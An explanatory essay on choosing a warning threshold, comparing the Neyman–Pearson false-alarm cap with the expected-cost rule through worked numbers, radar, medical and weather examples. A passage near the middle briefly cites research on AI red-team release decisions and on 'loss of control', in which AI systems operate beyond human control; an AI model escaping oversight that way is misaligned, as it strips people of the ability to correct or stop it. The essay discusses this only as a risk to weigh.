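# Neyman–Pearson and expected-cost rules for setting a warning criterion

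## What does a warning criterion decide?

A warning criterion is the level of evidence at which someone issues a warning. Storm forecasters, doctors who screen for cancer, and analysts who watch for an attack all have one. Their evidence varies in strength, but they must either issue a warning or stay quiet. The warner is the person or body that sets the criterion.

Two rules for choosing that point have become standard. The Neyman–Pearson rule, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, starts from a tolerable rate of false alarms. The expected-cost rule starts from how common the danger is and how bad each kind of mistake is. The two rules can put the criterion in very different places on the same evidence, and people have long argued over which one a rational warner should follow. Both depend on a few ideas from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that grew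 out of the wartime problem of spotting aircraft on radar.

### Why some errors are unavoidable

A case is *signal* if the danger is under way and *noise* if it is not. Signal cases tend to score higher than noise cases, but in practice the scores overlap, so the warner will make some errors wherever the criterion is set.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, explain the overlap with a simplified test for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high fluid pressure in the eye. A pressure reading below 10 always means a healthy eye and a reading above 40 always means disease, but anything in between can come from either. A clinician who diagnoses everyone above 10 finds nearly every case but also misdiagnoses many healthy people. Raising the cutoff to 35 avoids misdiagnosing nearly all the healthy people but misses more than half of the sick ones.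 Any cutoff between 10 and 35 produces some of both errors.

So a yes-or-no warning has four possible outcomes:

| | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| **The warner warns** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The warner stays quiet** | Miss | Correct silence |

A stricter (higher) criterion turns some false alarms into correct silences and, unavoidably, some hits into misses. A more lenient one does the reverse. Only better evidence, which overlaps less between cases with and without the hazard, can reduce both errors.

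*Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) describes a miss and a false alarm in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet but did not judge it hostile, and two of its missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 civilians aboard. McClelland thinks the miss probably made commanders in the Gulf more prone to the false alarm. Two events can't establish that, though experiments do show that people shift their criterion when the relative costs of the two errors change.

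People also apply criteria that nobody has set for them. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks, 121 using ultrasound and 133 using eddy-current displays. Swets, Dawes and Monahan report in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* that some technicians raised no false alarms, while others reported cracks in almost every sound specimen. Skill also varied a lot between bases, but such a wide range of false-alarm rates means that each technician was deciding privately how much evidence was enough.

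### An office with one indicator

Suppose an office watches for a single danger and scores one indicator each quarter. This example uses invented figures that keep the arithmetic easy.

In both noise and signal quarters, scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 in noise quarters and 2 in signal quarters. The *separation*, d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, so here d′ = 2. The *base rate*, p, is the probability that a quarter is signal before anyone looks at its score. Here it is 2%.

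Now let the office warn whenever the score reaches 1.645. Two numbers describe what follows.

The *false-alarm rate*, α, is the share of noise cases in which the office warns. Noise scores have mean 0, and 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so α = 5%.

The *hit rate* is the share of signal cases in which the office warns. Signal scores average 2, so the criterion is 0.355 standard deviations below their mean. About 64% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the hit rate is about 64% and the office misses the other 36% of signal cases.

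We can recover the separation from these two rates, since 1.645 plus 0.355 is 2. Any other criterion would give the same sum, so d′ doesn't change when the people using the detector become more or less cautious. For this reason, McClelland recommends d′ for judging how good a detector is.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a particular score points towards danger. It is the number of times more probable that score is under signal than under noise, or the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve. For these two curves the division simplifies to

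likelihood ratio at score x = e^(2x − 2)

A score of 1 lies halfway between the two averages and has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it favours neither. At 1.645 the ratio is about 3.6, and at 3 it is about 55. Because the ratio always rises with the score in this example, "warn at 1.645 or above" and "warn when the likelihood ratio is at least 3.6" are the same policy. The Neyman–Pearson and expected-cost rules both set a threshold on the likelihood ratio, so here each also sets a threshold on the score.

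If the office slides its criterion from very high to very low and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each stop, it gets the *ROC curve*. (The letters stand for "receiver operating characteristic", another leftover from electronics.) The curve contains every pair of rates that this indicator can deliver. Some points on it:

| Criterion | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Likelihood ratio at the criterion |
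|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 16% | 55 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 7.4 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 0.14 |

The last column is also the slope of the curve at each point. If the office lowers the criterion slightly, it also issues warnings for scores just below the old criterion, and the likelihood ratio of those scores determines how much the hit rate rises for a given rise in the false-alarm rate. Near a criterion of 1.645, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point raises the hit rate by about 3.6 points. Near 0, the same change raises the hit rate by about a seventh of a point. Swets and colleagues measure how strict a criterion is by this slope.

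Neither the ROC curve nor its slope depends on the base rate, so an office could know its curve exactly and still not know how many of its warnings will be false.

### Two ways of counting false alarms

In the example, about 79% of the alarms are false, even though the false-alarm rate is 5%. That rate is easily misread as the share of alarms that are false.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 quarters (250 years) with a 2% base rate, 20 are signal and 980 are noise.

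- Hits: 64% of 20, or about 12.8.
- False alarms: 5% of 980, or 49.
- All alarms: 12.8 + 49 = 61.8.
- False share: 49 ÷ 61.8 ≈ 79%.

This last quantity is the *false share of alarms*. It is the fraction of warnings that are false, whereas the false-alarm rate is the fraction of noise cases that trigger a warning. Assuming that each quarter is independent of the last, the office raises a false alarm about once every five years and a correct one about once every twenty years.

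The share of warnings that are false depends mostly on the base rate here. If the base rate rises to 20% and the indicator and criterion stay the same, the same calculation gives 40 false alarms and about 128 hits. The share of warnings that are false drops to 24%, while the false-alarm rate is still 5%.

When the danger is rare, even a much better detector still gives mostly false alarms. McClelland works through a workplace drug test with the same 2% base rate and 5% false-alarm rate but a hit rate of 95%. Per 1,000 employees it gives 19 hits and 49 false alarms, so 72% of the positive results are still wrong. The proportion is even higher for rarer dangers. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for a luggage scanner that the US Federal Aviation Administration was considering in the 1980s. It had a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and in normal use it would have produced five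 million false alarms for every real bomb. Those figures imply explosives in roughly one bag in 95 million.

Raising the criterion to 3 would cut the share of the office's alarms that are false to about 29%, but the office would then miss 84% of real dangers. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because the office makes the correct call in about 94% of quarters with the criterion at 1.645, while an office that never warned would be correct in 98%.

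An alarm that just meets the criterion is less likely to be correct than the average alarm. About 21% of the office's alarms are correct overall. But when the score just reaches 1.645, the prior odds of danger, 2 to 98, rise by a factor of 3.6 to about 7 to 98, so the chance that the danger is real is about 7%. A small shift in the criterion changes the decision only in these borderline cases, so choosing a criterion means deciding how to treat them.

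Even specialists mix up the two measures. The US National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* calls the false share the "false alarm ratio" and warns readers not to confuse it with the false alarm rate. *False alarms and close calls*, a study of American weather warnings, gives a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for tornado warnings in 2003, but this figure is the false share, meaning that about three warnings in four came to nothing. The same researchers corrected the label in *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), where they also found that 10 of 26 articles using the terms in American Meteorological Society journals departed from the accepted definitions. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret an official's promise of a low "false alarm rate".

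### The two rules and their inputs

The Neyman–Pearson rule caps the rate of one error, usually false alarms, and then minimizes the rate of the other. The expected-cost rule sets the criterion at the point where average cost is lowest, given the base rate and the costs of the two errors.

To apply the Neyman–Pearson rule, the office needs a cap on the false-alarm rate and the distribution of scores under noise. With a cap of 5%, it would set the criterion at 1.645, knowing nothing about the danger except that higher scores point towards it. It also needs the signal distribution to calculate the resulting hit rate or to combine several indicators into one score, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best way to combine them. The rule doesn't use the base rate or the costs. Swets and colleagues suggest it for cases where someone can say that a false-alarm rate of, for instance, 10% is acceptable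 and anything higher is intolerable.

*Evidence of Absence* (2026), a paper on alerting drivers to hazards they cannot see, follows this procedure, with a cap meant to reflect how many false alerts a person will tolerate. The system listens for hazards and makes a decision for each short window of sound. A cap of 1% came to 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. That figure is rough because it comes from only about six minutes of audio, but it shows that the number of false alarms a cap allows depends on how often the system decides, and the office in the example decides only four times a year.

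For the expected-cost rule, the office needs more inputs: the score distributions under both signal and noise, the base rate, and the *cost ratio*, R, which is the loss that a warning would have averted divided by the extra cost of a false alarm. Because the rule uses only this ratio, the office need not put a value on each outcome separately. A formula then converts the base rate and R into the likelihood ratio at which to warn. A common danger or a large R lowers the criterion, and a rare danger or costly false alarms raise it.

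*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses this rule to decide when a developer may release an AI model after red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Release then makes sense only if the test results are at least a hundred times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If the regulator considered releasing an unsafe model a thousand times as bad, the results would have to be at least a thousand times as probable.

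### Why an AI catastrophe is a hard case

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on AI risks may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. In the terms used here, they are choosing between false alarms and misses when the scores for real threats and for harmless cases overlap heavily.

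Most of the inputs to the expected-cost rule are missing. Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts they cite think this is implausible and others think it could end in human extinction, so there is no agreed base rate. The cost ratio is even harder to estimate, because the numerator of R requires a value for the loss of civilisation and nobody has a credible estimate of it.

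A Neyman–Pearson rule caps the rate of false alarms without requiring anyone to decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, but someone still has to choose the cap. A false alarm about AI could delay products and research that many people were counting on, and a miss could harm people who never used the technology. Few of them would have had a say in where the warner set the criterion.

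## How does the Neyman–Pearson rule set the criterion?

Any warning policy sorts the possible evidence into two groups: evidence on which the warner will warn, and evidence on which the warner will stay quiet. Call the first group the *warning region*. Its probability under noise is the false-alarm rate, and its probability under signal is the hit rate. The Neyman–Pearson rule chooses the region by solving a constrained problem:

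maximise the hit rate, subject to a false-alarm rate of at most α

For the office with one indicator, the region might be "any score of 1.645 or more", but it doesn't need to have a single cutoff. The office could warn only on scores between 1 and about 1.23, or on both very low and very high scores. Infinitely many regions have a false-alarm rate of 5%. By the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, the best of them is the one where the likelihood ratio is at least some number k, with k set so that the false-alarm rate is exactly α.

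### Spending a budget of false alarms

In the engineering lecture *ECE531 Lecture 2b*, Brown (2011) compares the problem to that of a hiker with $5 to spend on food. A candy bar has 200 calories and costs $2, a bag of nuts has 270 and costs $3, potato chips have 160 and cost $2, and crackers have 60 and cost $1. To get the most calories, the hiker ranks the items by calories per dollar and buys from the top until the money runs out. The hiker therefore buys the candy bar and the nuts, which together have 470 calories.

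In a warning problem, the false-alarm limit α is like a food budget, and hits are like calories. Warning on a given piece of evidence adds its probability under noise to the false-alarm rate and its probability under signal to the hit rate. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability under signal divided by the probability under noise, therefore corresponds to calories per dollar. In Brown's example, an observer sees three flips of a coin that lands heads 50% of the time under noise and 80% of the time under signal.

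| Heads | Probability under noise | Probability under signal | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 51.2% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 38.4% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 9.6% | 0.26 |
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.06 |

A false-alarm limit of 12.5% allows warning on three heads, which catches 51.2% of signal cases. A limit of 50% allows warning on two heads as well, which raises the hit rate to 89.6%. A limit of 10% is too low to warn every time three heads come up, so the best policy is to warn on three heads with probability 80%, decided by a random draw. Few people who issue warnings would want to defend that in public. The office doesn't need a random draw, because its scores vary continuously and it can set a criterion that meets any limit exactly.

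*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, explains the same idea in terms of marginal cost. The warner should keep enlarging the warning region as long as each small addition brings more hits than its false alarms are worth, and k is the exchange rate between the two. At α = 5%, the office's k is about 3.6. Choosing α therefore also sets this exchange rate, and the charge that the rule is inconsistent starts from that fact.

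### Why no other region does better

The proof compares the likelihood-ratio region with another region that has the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the likelihood-ratio rule warns at scores of 1.645 and above, and someone proposes warning on unusually high or low scores instead, at 1.96 and above or −1.96 and below. Noise scores fall in each region 5% of the time.

Both policies warn at 1.96 and above. Only the likelihood-ratio policy warns between 1.645 and 1.96, and only the rival warns at −1.96 and below. Each of these two ranges adds false alarms in 2.5% of noise quarters. In the first range the likelihood ratio is never below 3.6, so the range must contain at least 3.6 × 2.5%, or about 9%, of signal quarters, and it actually contains 12.3%. In the second range the ratio is always below 3.6, so the range must contain less than 9% of signal quarters, and it actually contains almost none.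 The rival therefore has a hit rate of 52%, against 64% for the likelihood-ratio policy.

The general argument has the same steps. Let A be the evidence on which only the likelihood-ratio policy warns, and B the evidence on which only the rival warns. Then

P(A | signal) ≥ k × P(A | noise) = k × P(B | noise) ≥ P(B | signal)

The first step holds because everything in A has a likelihood ratio of at least k. The equality holds because the two policies have the same false-alarm rate and share the rest of their regions. The last step holds because everything in B has a ratio below k. Adding the shared region's contribution to both sides shows that the likelihood-ratio policy's hit rate is at least as high as the rival's. A rival with a false-alarm rate below the limit does no better, since the equality then becomes another "≥".

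Neyman and Pearson (1933) published essentially this argument in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, and they also measured how much a poor choice of region raises the miss rate. In one of their examples, an experimenter takes five measurements, already knows their true average, and wants to detect an increase in their spread. When the false-alarm rate is held at 1% and the true spread is twice its normal value, the best test misses the change 42% of the time. A test based on the sample variance, which they suspected people had often used in such cases, misses it 49% of the time.

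The lemma matters more when the warner has several indicators to combine. Suppose the office has a second indicator that is as good as the first and independent of it in both signal and noise quarters. The two likelihood ratios then multiply, and their product depends only on the sum of the two scores. With α still at 5%, warning when the sum is high enough catches 88% of signal quarters. Without the lemma, an office might adopt a rule of thumb that does worse at the same false-alarm rate. Warning when either score is high enough catches 77% of signal quarters, and warning only when both are high enough catches 80%.

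### The office at 5% and at 1%

With its single indicator and a 5% cap, the office keeps its original criterion of 1.645 and hit rate of 64%. To meet a 1% cap it must raise the criterion to 2.33, the score that 1% of noise quarters exceed. That is 0.33 above the average signal score, so the hit rate falls to 37%.

Over 1,000 quarters with a 2% base rate, the stricter cap reduces false alarms from 49 to about 10 and hits from about 13 to about 7. The office would raise a false alarm about once every 25 years instead of once every five.

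A low α doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) complained that researchers often ran important experiments without checking their chance of detecting an error large enough to matter. With α at 1%, he wrote, that chance might be only 2%, and such an experiment isn't worth performing. In the office's setting, an indicator with these rates would have a separation of about 0.27. Its 2% hit rate would be barely better than the 1% achieved by warning at random in 1% of quarters. Neyman's remedies were to redesign the experiment, find a more powerful test, collect more observations, or raise α, the cap on the false-alarm rate.

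### What Neyman and Pearson claimed

Neyman and Pearson's 1933 paper opens with a dispute between two French mathematicians over whether a calculation of probabilities can show that stars that look unusually close together form a real group. Joseph Bertrand thought such tests could never be reliable. Émile Borel thought they could be, if the investigator chose the right feature of the data to test. Neyman and Pearson sided with Bertrand on individual hypotheses, for which they thought a test alone gives no "valuable evidence of the truth or falsehood". But they thought tests could serve as "rules to govern our behaviour". Someone who followed such rules would not be wrong too often "in the long run of experience". For instance, an investigator might arrange to reject true hypotheses no more than once in a hundred times.

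Philosophers have long disagreed about how to read this passage. *Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates* (2018), a chapter by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, reviews several readings. Ian Hacking read it in 1965 as leaving nothing between certainty and ignorance, a view of statistical inference he later withdrew. Mayo thinks critics have taken the passage out of context, which was Borel's caution against being impressed by a pattern that nobody had specified beforehand. The dispute is mostly about whether tests can support scientific conclusions, and it matters less for warnings. Issuing a warning is an action, so the warner needs a rule of behaviour, whatever else a test may provide.

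In these passages, Neyman and Pearson use "once in a hundred" as an illustration and do not say that α should be 5%. Later in the same paper, they work one example at 5%, with a cutoff of 1.6449, and another at 1%. Their 1928 paper, as quoted in *Significance, Power, and the Will to Believe* (2009), had suggested "5 in 100 or 5 in 1000".

Neyman and Pearson offered only a comparison with criminal trials to explain how to choose the cap. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had asked how many judges' votes a court should require to convict a prisoner. They replied that it depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, how dangerous released criminals are, and what people currently think is ethical. Mathematics can show how to control and minimise the two risks, they argued, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator". So they kept costs out of the theorem but expected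 its user to consider them when setting the cap.

In a second paper that year, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) looked for useful statements that would hold whatever the prior probabilities, or base rates. The false-alarm rate meets this requirement because it concerns only noise cases, however many there are. The hit rate also meets it, and according to Lehmann (2011), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory*, they introduced its technical name, "power", in this paper.

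With the criterion at 1.645, the office will raise a false alarm in at most 5% of all quarters and make an error of either kind in at most 36%, however common or rare the danger is. This guarantee doesn't cover the share of alarms that are false, which was 79% at one base rate and 24% at another.

In some problems, a single region is best against every version of the danger. For the office, the best region with a 5% false-alarm rate is everything above 1.645, whether signal scores average 1, 2 or 3. In their first 1933 paper, Neyman and Pearson wrote that in such cases even exact knowledge of the prior probabilities of the alternatives could not improve the test. This is true for a fixed α. Knowing the base rate could still give the office a good reason to choose a different α, which the theorem does not address.

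### Capping misses instead

The lemma holds whichever error the warner caps. If the two hypotheses are swapped, the same proof shows that a likelihood-ratio threshold also gives the fewest false alarms for a given rate of misses. Neyman defined the "error of the first kind" as whichever error is more important to avoid. In his example, a test of whether a food additive causes cancer, the manufacturer may most want to avoid a false finding that it does, while the customer will most want to avoid a false finding that it doesn't. They would therefore cap different errors, and Neyman called the choice subjective.

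In warning terms, the customer wants a *miss cap*. To limit misses to 5%, the office must set its criterion 1.645 standard deviations below the signal average, at 0.355. About 36% of noise scores exceed this criterion and cause false alarms. Limiting misses to 1% lowers the criterion to −0.33 and raises the false-alarm rate to 63%.

| Cap | Criterion | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Likelihood ratio at the criterion |
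|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms at most 1% | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 14 |
| False alarms at most 5% | 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 3.6 |
| Misses at most 5% | 0.355 | 36% | 95% | 0.28 |
| Misses at most 1% | −0.33 | 63% | 99% | 0.07 |

Under the strictest miss cap, the office would raise about 615 false alarms in 1,000 quarters (250 years), or about five every two years. Raising the hit rate from 95% to 99% would catch less than one additional danger in that time and add about 260 false alarms. As the last column shows, some scores that trigger a warning under this cap are 14 times more probable under noise than under signal, so the office would issue warnings when the evidence points to safety. It would have to do so to meet the cap, because with this much overlap a few real dangers also produce such scores. Any standard that requires action unless someone can rule out the danger works like a miss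 cap and can have the same problem.

The office can cap both errors only if the limits are loose enough for its indicator's separation of 2. Brown mentions a flu test that must have a false-positive rate of at most 10% and a detection rate of at least 75%. The office's indicator would just meet both requirements, with a hit rate of 76% at α = 10%. Holding both errors to 5% requires a separation of about 3.3, and holding both to 1% requires about 4.7, so no criterion would let the office meet either of these stricter limits.

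The two caps also require different knowledge. The office can apply a false-alarm cap using a record of scores from ordinary quarters. To apply a miss cap, it must know how scores behave when the danger is under way, especially how often a real danger looks harmless, and no record of that exists for a danger that has never happened.

### Can a long run justify a warning about a single event?

Neyman and Pearson defended their rule by arguing that anyone who follows it will not be wrong too often in the long run. This defence doesn't seem to apply to a catastrophe that can happen only once.

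In *Neyman and the Theory of Statistical Inference*, the statistician Bartlett illustrated the general objection with an engine driver who sees a large obstruction on the line. The driver brakes rather than reasoning that ignoring obstructions will be correct on most occasions. Bartlett concluded that statistical inference can't be expected to handle a unique or very rare event efficiently, and that such an event calls for broader reasoning.

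The example is consistent with the lemma. A large obstruction in plain view is far more probable if the line is blocked than if it is clear, so a likelihood-ratio policy would include it among the first evidence that triggers a warning. But the example does show that α describes the policy, not the particular warning. The office issues the same warning, under the same 5% cap, for a score of 1.65 and for a score of 5, though the likelihood ratio is under 4 in the first case and about 3,000 in the second. If the office publishes only the alarm and its α, readers can't tell these cases apart.

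Neyman argued that long-run error rates do not require the same test to recur, and he called the belief that they do a misunderstanding of the mathematics. His long run was the whole of "human experience", a mixed series of problems in fields such as astronomy, road traffic and radiation biology, each with its own α. Across such a series, the overall rate of the more important error will be close to the average of the chosen α's, even if no two problems are alike.

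He was right about the mathematics. A hundred offices watching for a hundred different dangers, each with a 5% cap, would together raise false alarms in about 5% of their noise cases. It is less clear why this should satisfy people who live under one of those dangers, and for the worst dangers the averaging fails. Later cases can balance a false alarm, but a missed catastrophe of the worst kind ends the series, so there are no later cases in which the hit rate could reach its promised value.

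Pearson, by contrast, separated routine decisions from "an isolated investigation of considerable importance" in a 1947 paper quoted by Mayo (1992) in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?* His example of an isolated investigation was a one-off trial of two kinds of naval shell, in which two of twelve shells of one kind and five of eight of the other failed to pierce armour plate. Pearson asked why people use the same tests in such cases. He suggested that they may be content to keep their errors rare across many unrelated investigations, or that imagining repetitions may help them judge the case in front of them. He declined to "dogmatize", but Mayo argues from his other work that he held the second view.

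Two ways of analysing the shells gave significance levels of 5.2% and 2.5%, on either side of the usual 5% threshold. Pearson thought that either result raised considerable doubt about whether one kind of shell was as good as the other, and that no responsible statistician would let an automatic rule decide. This is sensible advice for a panel of experts with one question and plenty of time, but it suits a standing warning service less well. When Air Force technicians each used their own judgement to inspect metal for cracks, their false-alarm rates varied wildly.

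For a one-off danger, the better defence of a false-alarm cap is that the noise repeats even if the danger can't. Every quarter with no catastrophe under way is another noise case, so the false-alarm rate is the ordinary frequency of warnings in those quarters. If the office promises at most 5% false alarms, outsiders can check the promise by counting the alarms that came to nothing, without agreeing on how likely the catastrophe is or how bad it would be. They can't check a promise of at most 5% misses in this way, because the catastrophe has never occurred. The office can only estimate the hit rate from a model, from drills or from milder dangers of a similar kind.

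That defence depends on recognising a noise quarter after it has passed. This is easier for a storm, which either arrives or doesn't, than for a slow danger, which may be well under way during many quiet quarters. An office that classifies all those quarters as noise will count early, correct warnings as false alarms. It will also set its criterion too high, because the scores it treats as background already reflect some of the danger.

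## How does the expected-cost rule set the criterion?

Under the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the warner chooses only one number, the cap α. Under the expected-cost rule, the warner instead states a base rate and the cost of each outcome, and calculates the criterion from them.

### Adding up the four outcomes

Suppose a correct warning from the office still costs $40 million, for precautions and for damage that the precautions can't prevent. A miss costs $140 million, a false alarm costs $10 million and a correct silence costs nothing. With H for the hit rate and α for the false-alarm rate, the average cost per quarter is

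p × [H × hit + (1 − H) × miss] + (1 − p) × [α × false alarm + (1 − α) × correct silence]

where the name of each outcome stands for its cost. An office that never warned would pay 2% of $140 million, or $2.8 million a quarter on average. Compared with never warning, each hit saves $100 million and each false alarm adds $10 million. Signal makes up 2% of quarters and noise 98%, so in millions of dollars

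average cost = 2.8 − 2H + 9.8α

Dividing the last two terms by 2 shows that the office should make H − 4.9α as large as possible.

Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, gives William Fox's short proof of which evidence should trigger a warning. Each piece of evidence in the warning region contributes its probability under signal minus 4.9 times its probability under noise. The total is largest when the region contains every piece of evidence with a positive contribution and none with a negative one, so the rule is to warn when the likelihood ratio is above 4.9.

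The 4.9 is the odds against danger, 98 to 2 or 49, divided by the cost ratio of 10. In general, the office should

warn when the likelihood ratio exceeds ((1 − p)/p) / R

where R = (cost of miss − cost of hit) / (cost of false alarm − cost of correct silence)

Nowak (2011) derives the same formula in *Introduction to Detection Theory* by comparing the average cost of the two decisions at each possible value of the evidence. When both distributions are normal with standard deviation 1 and the noise distribution has mean 0, the criterion is d′/2 + ln(likelihood-ratio threshold)/d′. For the office, this is 1 + ln(4.9)/2, or 1.79.

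The average cost at that criterion is about $1.99 million a quarter. The old criterion of 1.645 would cost $2.01 million, so a modest error in the criterion adds little to the cost here.

*Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (Brown, 2011) returns to the hiker, who must now fill a one-litre bottle as cheaply as possible. Tap water costs $0.25 a litre, iced tea $0.50, soda $1 and Red Bull $5, so the hiker chooses tap water. Similarly, at each score the office either warns or stays quiet, whichever has the lower expected cost. That choice depends only on the score, the base rate and the costs, whereas under a false-alarm cap, whether the office warns at a score of 1.7 depends on how much of the cap the higher scores have already used. A warner can therefore apply the expected-cost rule to a single case without appealing to a long run of similar decisions.

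### The same rule as a probability

It is often easier to state the rule in terms of the probability of danger once the evidence is in. Call that probability P. Warning saves the difference between a miss and a hit with probability P, and it wastes the extra cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − P. It is worthwhile on average when P/(1 − P) is greater than 1/R, or equivalently

warn when P exceeds 1/(1 + R)

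With R = 10, the threshold for P is 1/11, or about 9%. This agrees with the likelihood-ratio form, since a ratio of 4.9 turns prior odds of 2 to 98 into posterior odds of 1 to 10. The base rate doesn't appear in the threshold because P already includes it.

About ten in eleven warnings that only just meet this threshold will be false. This is acceptable if the costs are right, because the one correct warning saves as much as the ten false ones waste.

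Swets and colleagues give an example from breast cancer screening. A clinic that orders further tests when the probability of cancer reaches 5% might find 80% of cancers and alarm 20% of healthy women. If it lowered the threshold to 2%, it might find 95% of cancers but alarm 50% of healthy women. By the formula, the first threshold is right if R is 19 and the second if R is 49, so choosing between them means deciding how many needless follow-ups one early detection is worth.

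Weather forecasters use a simpler version, the *cost–loss rule*. Suppose a fruit grower can spend $2,000 on heaters that would fully protect a $50,000 crop from frost. A hit and a false alarm both cost C = $2,000, because the heaters cost the same whether or not frost comes. A miss costs L = $50,000, and a correct silence costs nothing. Then R = (L − C)/C, and 1/(1 + R) simplifies to C/L. The grower should light the heaters when the probability of frost exceeds 2,000/50,000, or 4%.

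A neighbour with the same heating bill but a crop worth $10,000 should heat only when the probability of frost reaches 20%. If the forecaster publishes the probability, both growers can apply their own thresholds, whereas a yes-or-no frost warning imposes one threshold on everyone.

### What larger cost ratios do to the office

The table keeps the base rate at 2% and the separation at 2, and changes only R.

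| R | Warn when the probability of danger exceeds | Criterion | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | False alarms in 1,000 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.79 | 3.6% | 58% | 36 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.64 | 26% | 91% | 255 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | −0.51 | 69% | 99.4% | 680 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | −1.66 | 95% | 99.99% | 932 |

Each tenfold increase in R lowers the criterion by 1.15. At R = 10 the office raises a false alarm about once every seven years, and at R = 100 about once a year. At R = 10,000 it warns in nearly every quarter and is silent about once every five years. (All of this assumes that people respond to the hundredth false alarm as they did to the first.)

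Without the indicator, the office would have only the 2% base rate to go on, which equals the warning threshold when R is 49. If R is lower, the office would never warn on the base rate alone, so it needs the indicator to find the quarters that deserve a warning. If R is higher, it would always warn, and the indicator is useful only for finding quarters in which it can safely not warn.

When R is very large, an indicator this weak hardly reduces expected cost. If each false alarm costs one unit and each miss costs R units, permanent warning costs 980 units over 1,000 quarters, whatever R is. Using the indicator reduces this to about 430 units when R = 100, but only to about 958 units when R = 10,000, a reduction of about 2%.

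The choice of R matters less when the evidence is better. If the separation were 4 instead of 2, increasing R from 10 to 10,000 would raise the false-alarm rate from 0.8% to 25%, and the hit rate would stay at or above 94%.

The base rate matters as much as R does. Here R stays at 100:

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 50 | 0.16% | 17% |
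| 0.2% | 5.0 | 3.6% | 58% |
| 2% | 0.49 | 26% | 91% |
| 20% | 0.04 | 73% | 99.5% |

The second row is almost the same as the R = 10 row in the previous table. Making the danger ten times rarer has nearly the same effect as making a miss ten times less important, because the threshold depends only on R multiplied by the odds of danger. Two advisers could therefore recommend the same criterion even if one assumes a base rate ten times higher and a cost ratio ten times lower than the other. If they disagree tenfold about only one of these, they will recommend very different criteria.

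### From radar receivers to blood tests

Swets and colleagues credit the formula to Wesley Peterson, Theodore Birdsall and William Fox, who derived it in 1954 while working out the best receiver for detecting a signal in noise. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, according to Acoustics Today (2021). The 1954 paper showed that a receiver that computes the likelihood ratio is best under several definitions of "best", including Neyman and Pearson's. The operator still had to choose how high the ratio must be to report a signal.

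Tanner, also at Michigan, applied the theory to human perception, and Swets and David Green developed it further. The theory reached medicine partly through a 1968 book by Lee Lusted, a co-founder of the Society for Medical Decision Making. Commercial weather forecasters were using the formula by 1975. Swets returned to the problem in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (1992).

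Blood tests for HIV in the 1980s show what can happen when nobody applies it. Swets and colleagues compare three widely used tests, each with a threshold that its manufacturer had chosen without publishing a reason:

| Test | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17% | 95% | 0.40 |
| Second | 5% | 92% | 1.20 |
| Third | 12% | 79% | 1.15 |

The first two tests were about equally accurate and differed mainly in where the manufacturer had set the threshold. The first detected three more of every hundred infected people but wrongly flagged twelve more of every hundred uninfected people. Swets and colleagues saw no good reason to approve both for the same settings.

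The manufacturers had set these thresholds for screening donated blood, and laboratories kept them when they began using the tests to diagnose people, even across groups with very different infection rates. The estimated rates per 100,000 people were 30 among low-risk blood donors, 150 among military recruits and 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad (R = 1), the right threshold would be a likelihood ratio of about 3,300 for the low-risk donors and 1.2 for the clinic visitors.

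By the same formula, the first test's threshold of 0.40 would be right for clinic visitors if R were about 3, and for low-risk donors if R were about 8,300. An R of 8,300 could be defended for donated blood, since discarding a clean pint does little harm and transfusing an infected one is disastrous. It is much harder to defend when a false alarm means telling a healthy person that they may have HIV.

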